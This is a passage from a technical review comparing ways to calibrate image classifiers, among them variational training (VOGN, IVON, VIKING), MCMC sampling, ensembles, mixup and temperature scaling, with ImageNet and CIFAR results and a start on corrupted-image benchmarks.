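VOGN's ECE is less than half that of SGD, with similar accuracy and NLL. The difference of 0.038 is about six times the noise floor for 50,000 images and 20 bins. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from averaging predictions, because Osawa and colleagues give no result for VOGN's mean network. OGN can't stand in for that network, since it also trains without noise and ends up with different weights. OGN reached 85.3% accuracy on the training images, compared with 73.9% for VOGN, so some of its poor calibration probably comes from overfitting.

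Results in the same study depended heavily on settings. Increasing the prior variance tenfold raised VOGN's validation accuracy but also widened the gap between training and validation accuracy from 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout was extremely sensitive to its dropout rate, and even a rate of 0.1 did badly on ImageNet. At a rate of 0.05, its ECE is 0.012 in the paper's main results, the lowest of all the methods, but 0.064 in a more detailed table for the same network. This discrepancy makes it safer not to rank dropout against VOGN on these figures.

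### How IVON works

VOGN needs a separate gradient for every image, which standard software does not provide and which makes training slower. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed this requirement with Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). For each weight, IVON keeps a mean m, a curvature h and a running gradient g. It starts with m at the usual initial weights and h at a chosen value h₀. Each step then goes as follows:

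1. **Sample the weights.** Draw θ = m + σε, with a fresh standard normal ε for each weight.
2. **Take the gradient.** Compute the gradient ĝ of the batch's loss at θ.
3. **Estimate the curvature.** Set ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m)/σ².
4. **Smooth the gradient.** Set g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ. Dividing g by 1 − β₁ᵗ at step t gives ḡ, which corrects for starting at zero.
5. **Update the curvature.** Set h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ), where δ is the weight decay.
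6. **Move the mean.** Set m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
7. **Update the width.** Set σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training images.

Step 3 works because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 1 at the mean and a curvature of 4, and σ is 0.1. A draw 0.1 above the mean has a gradient of 1.4, so ĥ is 1.4 × 0.1/0.01 = 14. A draw 0.1 below the mean has a gradient of 0.6, which gives −6. The two estimates average to 4, the correct curvature, although each is far off.

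These noisy estimates need heavy smoothing. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set β₂ to 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁶, which averages the curvature over roughly 200,000 steps. A single estimate can also be negative, and a negative h + δ would make the width in step 7 meaningless. The last term in step 5 keeps h + δ positive. If y is the change in h without that term, divided by h + δ, the full update multiplies h + δ by 1 + y + y²/2, which is never less than ½.

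Step 7 calculates the width from h, so the width doesn't need to be stored. IVON therefore keeps the same number of values per weight as Adam, which stores a running average of squared gradients. Training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 0.38 hours with IVON, SGD or AdamW (a common variant of Adam), and 0.68 hours with VOGN.

### IVON's results on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs with each method. They tested IVON twice, once using only the mean weights and once averaging the predictions of 64 networks sampled from the learned weight distribution.

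| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.349 | 0.066 ± 0.002 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.326 | 0.038 ± 0.009 |
| IVON, mean network | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.316 | 0.035 ± 0.002 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.315 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |

IVON's mean network uses no sampling at test time, so its row separates the effect of better training from the effect of sampling. The mean network is much better calibrated than the AdamW network, but its ECE is only 0.003 lower than SGD's, well within the variation between SGD runs. There is therefore no good evidence that IVON's training alone improves calibration over SGD. Averaging 64 draws from the same learned distribution lowers the ECE by another 0.013, which is several times the variation between runs and more than twice the noise floor for 15 bins.

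Sampling barely changes accuracy or the Brier score. The small change in the Brier score is consistent with the drop in ECE, because the Brier score includes the squared calibration error. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were equal in every bin, its square would fall only from about 0.0012 to 0.0005.

Sampling does not help every network. Shen and colleagues also trained four networks on Tiny ImageNet:

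| Network | Weights | ECE, mean network | ECE, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| PreResNet-110 | 4 million | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 million | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20 | 272,000 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

The ResNet-20 was probably too small to overfit much, and its mean network was already well calibrated. Sampling tripled its ECE and barely changed its accuracy, as one would expect if averaging lowered the confidence of a network that was not overconfident.

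Shen and colleagues report that IVON "does not go well with batch normalization layers" and leave the reason open. Their ImageNet ResNet-50 instead used filter response normalization, which rescales the values for each image without using the other images in the batch. The SGD and AdamW networks in the table used it too, so the comparison is fair, but the result may not hold for the standard ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization. VOGN worked with batch normalization, so the problem does not affect all variational training.

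The initial curvature h₀ sets the width of the weight distribution at the start of training. On ImageNet, h₀ was 0.05, which gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.004. In tests with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, h₀ = 0.01 gave an ECE of 0.102 and an accuracy of 86.7%, h₀ = 0.5 gave 0.007 and 92.7%, and h₀ = 5 gave 0.033 and 92.3%. A poor choice of h₀ can therefore worsen calibration by more than sampling improves it, and choosing h₀ by its results resembles fitting a temperature.

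### VIKING

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *VIKING* that IVON tends to learn nearly the same variance for every weight, and they argue that its posterior approximation is therefore inaccurate. The slow smoothing of IVON's curvature estimate, h, may be part of the reason. With the CIFAR-10 settings that Shen and colleagues used, training takes 200,000 steps and β₂ is 1 − 10⁻⁵, so about 14% of h's starting value of 0.5, or 0.07, remains at the end. Every weight whose true curvature is far below 0.07 would then have nearly the same variance.

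VIKING learns only two widths, but applies them to directions in weight space instead of to individual weights. It builds on the loss-preserving variant of the kernel-projected posterior. If P now stands for the projection onto the kernel, the covariance is

Σ = σ_ker² P + σ_im² (I − P).

In the example with two weights, the kernel is the direction in which their sum stays fixed. With σ_im = 0.1 and σ_ker = 1, the sum has a variance of 0.02 and the difference a variance of 2, close to the exact values of 0.01 and 2. An independent Gaussian cannot come close to both values, whatever its widths.

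Training adjusts the mean and both widths to minimise the variational objective. For each batch, the method splits random noise into a part inside the kernel and a part outside it, scales each part by its own width, and adds both to the mean. The divergence from the prior has an exact formula that needs only the number of dimensions in the kernel, which the method can estimate from the same random draws. If changes inside the kernel had no effect on the training loss, σ_ker would settle at the width of the prior, so the prior would determine how uncertain the network is about unfamiliar images.

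On ImageNet, preserving only the losses would impose 1.28 million conditions on the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 and leave at least 24 million free directions. The projections still require additional passes over the training images in every epoch. Fadel and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance across a range of tasks, models and data sets, but that summary does not establish how VIKING would affect the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

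### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

A Gaussian around one solution misses other, quite different settings of the weights that fit the data equally well. Markov chain methods need no such formula for the posterior. The simplest version for large data sets, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, changes the usual training step to

w ← w − α ∇U(w) + √(2α) ε,

where U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), ε is fresh standard normal noise and a small batch supplies an estimate of the gradient. The gradient pulls the weights towards the peak of the posterior and the noise pushes them away. With very small steps, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

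Larger steps distort the result. If U is a parabola with curvature H, the correct variance is 1/H, but the chain's variance is 1/(H(1 − αH/2)) even with exact gradients. When αH = 0.5, the chain's variance is a third too large. Small steps avoid the error, but the chain then moves so slowly that it rarely leaves the region where it started.

*Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that varies the step size in cycles. Each cycle begins with large steps and no added noise, which moves the weights to a new region. As the steps shrink, the method adds noise and collects samples until the cycle ends. On a toy distribution with 25 separate peaks, a cyclical chain found 6.7 peaks on average, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary chain.

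The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 trained for 120 epochs in three cycles, with three samples taken per cycle. The chains used a variant of the sampler with momentum. Snapshot ensembles use the same cycles without the added noise.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Cycles | Noise | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | no | no | 76.05% | 0.960 |
| Ordinary chain | no | yes | 76.27% | 0.931 |
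| Snapshot ensemble | yes | no | 77.14% | 0.894 |
| Cyclical chain | yes | yes | 77.11% | 0.888 |

Cycles without noise lowered the NLL by 0.065 compared with a single SGD network, and adding noise lowered it by only another 0.006. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging networks from different regions, as a deep ensemble does. Zhang and colleagues give no ECE for these networks. Accuracy also rose by about one percentage point, so we cannot tell from the lower NLL how much calibration improved.

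### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Small batches and finite steps both introduce errors that these chains never correct. Full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids them by using all the training images for every gradient and checking its own accuracy:

1. Give the current weights a random velocity.
2. Simulate how they would slide over the surface U for a fixed time, using many small steps.
3. Accept the final position with a probability that depends on how accurately the simulation conserved energy. Otherwise, keep the old weights.

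Izmailov and colleagues applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the whole training set. Longer steps would have needed fewer gradient computations, but in a test on CIFAR-10 the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5% as the steps became fifty times longer. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and averaged the predictions of the remaining 720 samples.

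On both data sets, the averaged prediction had higher accuracy and better NLL than a single SGD network or a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The methods ranked differently by ECE on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the simple variational method was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

It is uncertain how close these samples are to the exact posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the three CIFAR-10 chains on corrupted images and found that their accuracies differed by up to 8%, much more than the variation within a chain, although fully converged chains should agree. The samples served as the reference in a 2021 competition on approximating the posterior. According to Shen and colleagues, the winning entry, a mixture of several runs of an early version of IVON, had 78.7% agreement with the reference on CIFAR-10, and the next two entries had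 77.8% and 77.3%.

This experiment did not use ImageNet, which has about 31 times as many training images as the CIFAR subset and needs a much larger network. The results therefore do not show whether the exact posterior of an ImageNet ResNet would be calibrated.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 the advantage of "cold" posteriors mentioned earlier. They raised the posterior to a power,

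p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) · p(w))^(1/T),

where T is a temperature that acts on the weight distribution, not on the logits. For a Gaussian posterior it multiplies the variance by T, so a cold posterior has a T below 1. In their experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews, T = 1 did worse than a single SGD network, and lower temperatures helped considerably.

**Data augmentation.** Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to augmentation, because the effect disappeared when they reran the experiment without it, whereas batch normalization made little difference. Random crops and flips show the network more variety than the original images contain, so a formula that counts only those images arguably makes the posterior too wide. VOGN corrects for this. Osawa and colleagues found that augmentation without a correction harmed VOGN's calibration, so they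 counted ImageNet's training set as five times its actual size, which cuts the variance of a weight that the data determine well to about a fifth.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual Gaussian priors caused the poor results. Izmailov and colleagues tested many prior widths on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, and every one gave better results than SGD. The width of the prior is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although all these priors could share some other fault.

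Zhang and colleagues also found that tempering helped. They suggest that large networks have more capacity than the problem justifies, and that tempering allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. Statisticians have found tempered posteriors useful for misspecified models in other settings, but the ImageNet and CIFAR results do not test this explanation separately.

**Inaccurate sampling.** A chain whose steps are too large produces a distribution that is too wide, and lowering the temperature would partly compensate. This could matter for the film reviews, where crops and flips cannot explain the benefit of a lower temperature. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same text network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and got the best accuracy and NLL at T = 1. Slightly colder posteriors still had a somewhat lower ECE, so the best temperature for calibration may differ from the best one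 for accuracy and NLL.

Augmentation has the strongest direct evidence for images, and it is standard practice on ImageNet. Bayes' rule therefore does not determine how wide an ImageNet network's weight distribution should be. Researchers have to choose the width, whether through a posterior temperature, VOGN's factor of five or IVON's starting curvature, and their choice directly affects how confident the averaged prediction is.

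## Sampled weights compared with temperature scaling and ensembles

On ImageNet, scaling with a single fitted temperature lowers the ECE of an IVON-trained ResNet-50 more than averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks. Sampling also raises accuracy slightly, which temperature scaling cannot do. Combining separately trained networks improves accuracy and NLL more than sampling does, although their averaged predictions often need a separately fitted temperature.

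### The same weights, used in different ways

Wieczorek and colleagues took the ImageNet ResNet-50 weights that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON and changed only how the networks make predictions, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The results are averages over five training runs. The last column below gives the largest share of images a network can classify, starting with those of highest confidence, with at most 1% of them classified wrongly.

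| Method | Time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Share answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.0348 | 23.7% |
| Mean network with a temperature | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.0134 | 23.5% |
| 2 draws | 2.0 | 76.4% | 0.91 | 0.0118 | 22.2% |
| 4 draws | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 0.0160 | 23.0% |
| Variance propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 0.0140 | 23.8% |

Shen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.022 with 64 draws. Temperature scaling lowers the mean network's ECE by about 0.021, while using 64 draws lowers it by about 0.013 and takes 64 times the computation per image. On ImageNet, temperature scaling also gave a lower ECE than SWAG.

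Two draws have the lowest ECE in the table, but also the worst accuracy and NLL. Their ECE is 0.0016 lower than that of temperature scaling. This difference is larger than the variation between training runs but well below the noise floor of 0.005 for 50,000 images and 15 bins. Repeating the training does not remove that noise if the test images stay the same. ECE with equal-mass bins gives the same order, with 0.0115 for two draws and 0.0131 for temperature scaling.

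Averaging only two or four sampled networks lowers accuracy because each is somewhat worse than the mean network, and the averaging does not fully make up for it. It also ranks the images less well. With an error limit of 5%, the mean network can answer 58.4% of the images, while two draws can answer only 56.0%. At a limit of 0.5%, temperature scaling raises the mean network's share from 7.1% to 10.2%, but this result depends on very few mistakes, since a share of 7.1% on 50,000 images would allow only 17 wrong answers.

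### Variance propagation

Variance propagation estimates the effect of random weights in a single pass, without drawing any networks. Each value inside the network becomes a mean and a variance, and every layer updates both. Wieczorek and colleagues call their version Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). It works as follows:

1. **Start with the image.** The pixels are known, so their variance is zero.
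2. **Apply a linear or convolutional layer.** For one weight W, one input x and a bias b, the output has

   mean = μ_W μₓ + μ_b,

   variance = (σ_W² + μ_W²)σₓ² + σ_W² μₓ² + σ_b².

With many inputs, CVP adds up the contributions as if they were independent. It then applies the activation function, which in ResNets is ReLU and replaces negative values with zero. CVP assumes that the input to ReLU is normally distributed and calculates the exact mean and variance of the output under that assumption. The normalisation layer divides values by a measure of their spread, which is itself uncertain. CVP uses the expected squared spread, so the layer becomes a simple rescaling. At the shortcut, CVP adds the means and the variances of the block's input and output, as if the two were independent. Finally, it draws logits from the resulting normal distribution, applies the softmax to each draw and averages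 the probabilities.

As an example of the second step, suppose a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.01, its input has mean 3 and variance 0.04, and the bias is fixed at zero. The output then has mean 6 and variance 0.25, of which about 0.16 comes from the uncertain input and 0.09 from the uncertain weight.

CVP differs from an earlier method called Streamlining in the next two steps. Suppose a value has mean 0 and variance 1 when it reaches a ReLU. The ReLU outputs a positive number half the time, so its mean output is about 0.40. Streamlining approximates the ReLU by a straight line around the input mean and gets 0, the same as the mean network. The methods also differ in normalisation layers. If the means have a squared spread of 1 and the individual values have an average variance of 0.44, CVP divides by about √1.44 = 1.2, while Streamlining divides by 1. Streamlining's means therefore match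 the mean network's up to and including the logits, and only its variances contain new information.

Treating the values as independent causes errors that build up from layer to layer. For example, the output of a ResNet block depends on the input that the shortcut adds to it. CVP corrects for these errors with scale factors, which multiply the variance before activation functions and normalisation layers. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors by minimising NLL on the same held-out images used to fit the temperature, with the weights fixed.

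CVP therefore includes a fitted correction of its own. Wieczorek and colleagues averaged results over six benchmarks, three for ordinary image classification and three for answering questions about images. The mean network had an ECE of 0.054. CVP had 0.041 without any fitted factors and 0.022 with them, so more than half of the improvement came from fitting. Plain temperature scaling gave 0.030.

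For the ImageNet ResNet-50, CVP and temperature scaling have practically the same ECE. CVP has slightly better accuracy and NLL, and it needs less computation than four draws. It hardly improves the ranking of images, since the share answered at 1% error rises only from 23.7% to 23.8%. The gain is larger for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where this share rises from 52.8% to 56.9%, while temperature scaling lowers it to 51.9%. Random weights can add information about which answers to trust, but they add very little in the ResNet-50.

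### Whether more draws make the network underconfident

The ECE of the IVON ResNet-50 rises from 0.012 with two draws to 0.016 with four and 0.022 with 64. Accuracy rises too, while averaging over more draws can only lower the expected confidence. The ECE probably rises because confidence falls below accuracy and the gap widens with more draws.

Wieczorek and colleagues do not report whether the gaps reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, but their published figures limit the possibilities. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so mean confidence with two draws was at most 0.764 + 0.012 = 0.776. With 64 draws, it should be no higher. Accuracy with 64 draws was 0.775, so mean confidence was at most about 0.001 above it. Since the ECE was 0.022, underconfident bins must contribute at least 0.010. The rest could come from overconfident or underconfident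 bins.

This calculation combines two studies, which may have used different test images and bins. Their results for the mean network agree closely, with accuracies of 77.2% and 77.30% and ECEs of 0.0348 and 0.035. This is some evidence that the images were the same, but little evidence that the bins were, because a network that is overconfident in every bin has the same ECE wherever the bin boundaries are. With 64 draws, the predictions may be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, so the choice of bins could affect the ECE.

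The results of the two studies follow a regular trend. If the effect of using only M draws shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as it roughly does for independent draws, extrapolating from the results for two and four draws gives an accuracy of 77.4% and an ECE of 0.020 with 64 draws, close to what Shen and colleagues measured. By the same estimate, matching the mean network's accuracy takes about ten draws. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 with IVON, averaging beat the mean network only with more than eight draws.

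If underconfidence is the main problem with 64 draws, fitting a temperature slightly below 1 to the averaged probabilities should reduce the ECE while keeping the better accuracy. A fair comparison between sampling and temperature scaling would include this combination, but neither study's ImageNet comparison does.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with deep ensembles, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. One ensemble averaged five networks trained with SGD. Another, which they call Multi-IVON, combined five separately trained IVON models, each with its own weight distribution.

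| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Five SGD networks | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| Five IVON models | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.087 | 0.029 |

An ensemble of five IVON models has the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but a much higher ECE than a single IVON model. The single model's ECE of 0.008 is about as low as can be measured with 10,000 test images. In this comparison, Monte Carlo dropout and VOGN also have an ECE of 0.008, while SWAG has 0.024 and last-layer Laplace has 0.033.

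The increase must come from underconfidence, at least on average. A single IVON model has a mean confidence of at most 0.927 + 0.008 = 0.935. If the five models resemble it, the mean confidence of their averaged predictions is also at most 0.935, but those predictions are correct on 94.4% of the images. Mean confidence is therefore at least 0.009 too low, and 0.029 too low if every bin is underconfident. The SGD networks started out overconfident, so averaging them could improve calibration.

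#### Averaging before fitting the temperature

Rahaman and Thiery show how much the order of averaging and temperature scaling matters. They trained ResNets on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, without mixup, and combined the networks in several ways.

| Networks on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 1.17 | 0.098 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 0.782 | 0.059 |
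| Single networks, each with a temperature | 70.8% | 1.07 | 0.021 |
| Average of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.859 | 0.132 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.770 | 0.034 |

Calibrating each network before averaging gives the worst ECE in the table, higher than that of the uncalibrated single networks. Averaging raises accuracy by almost eight percentage points but not confidence, so the averaged prediction is strongly underconfident. In all the experiments, the best temperature for the averaged prediction was below 1, which raised its confidence.

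Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying the same temperature to every member, chosen so that the average is calibrated. This leaves the members slightly overconfident, which averaging then corrects. It worked about as well as the simpler method of averaging first and then scaling. Replacing the mean with a median or with a mean that leaves out extreme predictions did not consistently help.

Without temperature scaling, adding networks to an ensemble can worsen its calibration while improving its predictions. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the ensemble grew from one network to 15, its ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.139 and its Brier score fell from 0.464 to 0.432. Fitting a temperature to the 15 networks' averaged predictions reduced the ECE to 0.032 and the Brier score to 0.406. The small training set exaggerates these effects, but they are in the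 same direction as for Multi-IVON.

#### Ensembles combined with mixup or label smoothing

Mixup or averaging alone can improve the calibration of an overconfident network, but together they can lower its confidence too far.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports that mixup raised the accuracy but worsened the ECE of three methods, tested with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The methods were deep ensembles of four networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, and BatchEnsemble with four members. BatchEnsemble members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member multiplies the entry in row i and column j by its own rᵢsⱼ, so each member adds only two vectors per layer. On CIFAR-100, only the classifiers trained with mixup were underconfident, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than the single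 mixup network. Label smoothing caused the same problem on CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 0.2 or more of the target probability away from the true class.

CAMixup applies mixup only to classes on which the classifier is overconfident. After each training epoch, it compares accuracy with confidence for each class on validation images, then switches mixup on or off for that class. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the epochs and for cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Compared with ordinary mixup, it cut BatchEnsemble's ECE to less than a fifth and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

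The ImageNet evidence is weaker. For a ResNet-50 with BatchEnsemble, mixup changed the ECE from 0.020 to 0.021, which could easily be noise. CAMixup reached an ECE of 0.015 with 77.4% accuracy, but its improvement over mixup is roughly the size of the noise floor, so it is suggestive at best.

Wen and colleagues cite ImageNet ECEs from other work: 0.030 for deep ensembles, 0.017 for a Bayesian relative of BatchEnsemble, and 0.018 for a single ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing. These figures are hard to rank precisely because training and evaluation differed, but they suggest that changing the training recipe can lower ECE as much as an ensemble can.

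### Comparing methods after fitting each one's temperature

If a temperature can remove most of a method's calibration error, comparing methods without one partly measures how lucky their default temperatures are. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, therefore fit a separate temperature to every method before comparing NLL:

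1. Split the test images at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and calculate the NLL on the other, then swap the halves.
3. Repeat this with five random splits and average the results.

Fitting a temperature can reverse the ranking of two methods. Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a ResNet-50 deep ensemble its own random crop and flip of the ImageNet test image, a technique called test-time augmentation. This improved accuracy but worsened the ensemble's NLL when no temperature was fitted. With a fitted temperature, the augmented ensemble had a better NLL than the plain one. The unusually severe crops had harmed calibration, which milder crops did not do.

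Fitting a separate temperature for each method also shrinks the apparent advantage of random weights. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary single network then came close to dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, except when the architecture was VGG-16.

#### How many networks each method is worth

Ashukha and colleagues put the remaining differences on a common scale by calculating a "deep ensemble equivalent", the size of the smallest deep ensemble that matches a method's NLL when both use a fitted temperature. If ensembles of two and three networks have NLLs of 0.80 and 0.78, a method with an NLL of 0.79 has a deep ensemble equivalent of 2.5 networks.

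They trained 50 separate ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for this purpose, and 128 of each architecture on each CIFAR data set. The results below are for a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One of the methods, fast geometric ensembling, saves networks while the learning rate rises and falls in short cycles near the end of training.

| Method | Worth of 10 draws | Worth of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 100 |
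| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| SWAG | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Laplace with Kronecker factors | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Methods that stay near one trained network soon stop improving with more draws. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a hundred dropout masks were equivalent to an ensemble of only 1.1 networks. Methods that visit several regions of weight space gain more from extra draws, which fits the earlier ImageNet results for cyclical sampling.

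On ImageNet, the other methods again performed much worse than deep ensembles with the same number of members. Snapshot ensembles stopped improving early there, possibly because their learning-rate cycles were badly chosen.

These scores measure overall predictive quality more than calibration. Once every method has a fitted temperature, NLL and accuracy have a correlation above 0.95. A deep ensemble's high score therefore mostly reflects better predictions, and is weak evidence that its uncorrected confidence can be trusted. The comparison also predates IVON, and its variational method trained the means in the ordinary way first and only then the widths, so a newer method could score higher.

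#### Random images instead of random weights

Test-time augmentation tests more directly whether the weights need to be random, because it can use a single fixed network with a new crop and flip of the image for each pass. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues found that its NLL, measured with a fitted temperature, came close to that of a plain deep ensemble with the same number of passes. Augmentation also improved variational inference and the Laplace approximation, but only to about the level of a single ordinary network with augmentation, so the random weights added almost nothing in those two cases.

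Augmentation also changed the best width for the Laplace distribution. Ashukha and colleagues multiplied the distribution's noise by a factor tuned on held-out images, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet the best factor fell from 6.8 without augmentation to 2.0 with it. The randomly augmented images supplied some of the disagreement between predictions that would otherwise have come from the weights.

### Training, memory and prediction costs

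Shen and colleagues report that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs takes about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs with SGD, AdamW or IVON. The table counts this as one run. A copy of the weights takes up about 0.1 gigabytes.

| Method | Training | Stored copies of the weights | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a temperature | 1 run | 1 | 1 pass |
| One network with test-time augmentation | 1 run | 1 | 1 pass per crop |
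| IVON, 64 draws | 1 run | 2 | 64 passes |
| IVON with variance propagation | 1 run, plus fitting the scale factors | 2 | 1 pass, 2.9 times as long |
| SWAG, 30 draws | 1 run and 10 more epochs | 22 | 30 passes |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 1 joint run | slightly more than 1 | 4 passes |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 runs | 5 | 5 passes |
| Five IVON models, 64 draws each | 5 runs | 10 | 320 passes |

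Variance propagation also roughly doubles the memory used during a pass, because it stores a variance for every value inside the network. IVON stores two values for each weight, a mean and a width, and any number of networks can be sampled from them.

Sampling weights can take less training than a deep ensemble but more computation per prediction. On the CIFAR data sets, Ashukha and colleagues found that snapshot, cyclical and fast geometric methods typically matched the quality of a deep ensemble with two to five times fewer training epochs. However, they could need up to 25 times as many passes per test image, and a poorly chosen learning-rate cycle could cancel the reduction in training. A deep ensemble is therefore better for a classifier that will label many millions of images, while sampling suits someone who can do only one training run and has few images to classify. If the only aim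 is a lower ECE on ordinary photographs, temperature scaling is an option that needs some labelled held-out images but adds almost no computation to each prediction.

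## Calibration on corrupted and shifted images

ECE still makes sense on shifted images, because their true classes are among those the network has learned. In tests on corrupted ImageNet photographs, deep ensembles stayed much better calibrated than single networks, while temperature scaling lowered ECE by about 0.03 however badly the images were damaged. The evidence on stochastic weights within a single network is mixed. Networks with weights sampled from near-exact posteriors have lost far more accuracy than ordinary networks on some corruptions.

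### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset made by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
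| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

This gives 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Most of the corruptions imitate problems that occur in real cameras. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how networks perform on corruptions that were not in their training data.

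They also made one extra corruption type for each group. Averages are not directly comparable between papers that use different types. The two ImageNet comparisons below include the four extra types but leave out motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, for a total of 16 types and 80 test sets.

Newer networks lose part of their advantage over older ones when images are corrupted. On clean images, a ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet, a network from 2012. On ImageNet-C, it makes about 77% as many, averaged over the 15 types of corruption, with a range from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur.

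### Why a temperature fitted on clean images need not carry over

A fitted temperature turns the same logits into the same confidence, whether the image is sharp or blurred. Suppose a two-class network gets 90% of a group of clean images right, and its top logit exceeds the other by 3 on each of them. Its uncorrected confidence is 0.95, and a temperature of 1.37 lowers it to the correct 0.90. If the network gets only 70% right on blurred images with the same logit difference, its corrected confidence is still 0.90. The temperature reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy on the blurred images from 0.25 to 0.20, but closing it would take a temperature of 3.5.

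Fitting the temperature on shifted images would help reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same logits. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) tested a VGG16 network on shifted CIFAR-10 images in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*. Many wrong answers kept high confidence after temperature scaling and after two more flexible corrections, even though the researchers appear to have fitted these on labelled images from the shifted set.

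Shao and colleagues instead use a small network that takes the logits as input and has one additional output class, "misclassified". A high probability for this class lowers the confidence in the original answer. They report a lower ECE and Brier score than with the other corrections. The method still needs some labelled images from the new source, which users will not have when the shift is unexpected.

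### The first large comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether methods that average over several networks or sets of weights avoid this problem. They trained ResNet-50 networks on clean ImageNet images for 90 epochs and compared six methods:

- an ordinary network with fixed weights
- an ordinary network with a temperature fitted on clean held-out images
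- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- Monte Carlo dropout throughout the network
- dropout before the last layer only
- variational inference for the last layer only, with independent weights.

The methods with random weights or masks averaged 128 draws. The first three columns of figures below summarise the 80 corrupted test sets. The last column gives the mean over the 16 corruptions at the highest severity, calculated from the same predictions by Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*.

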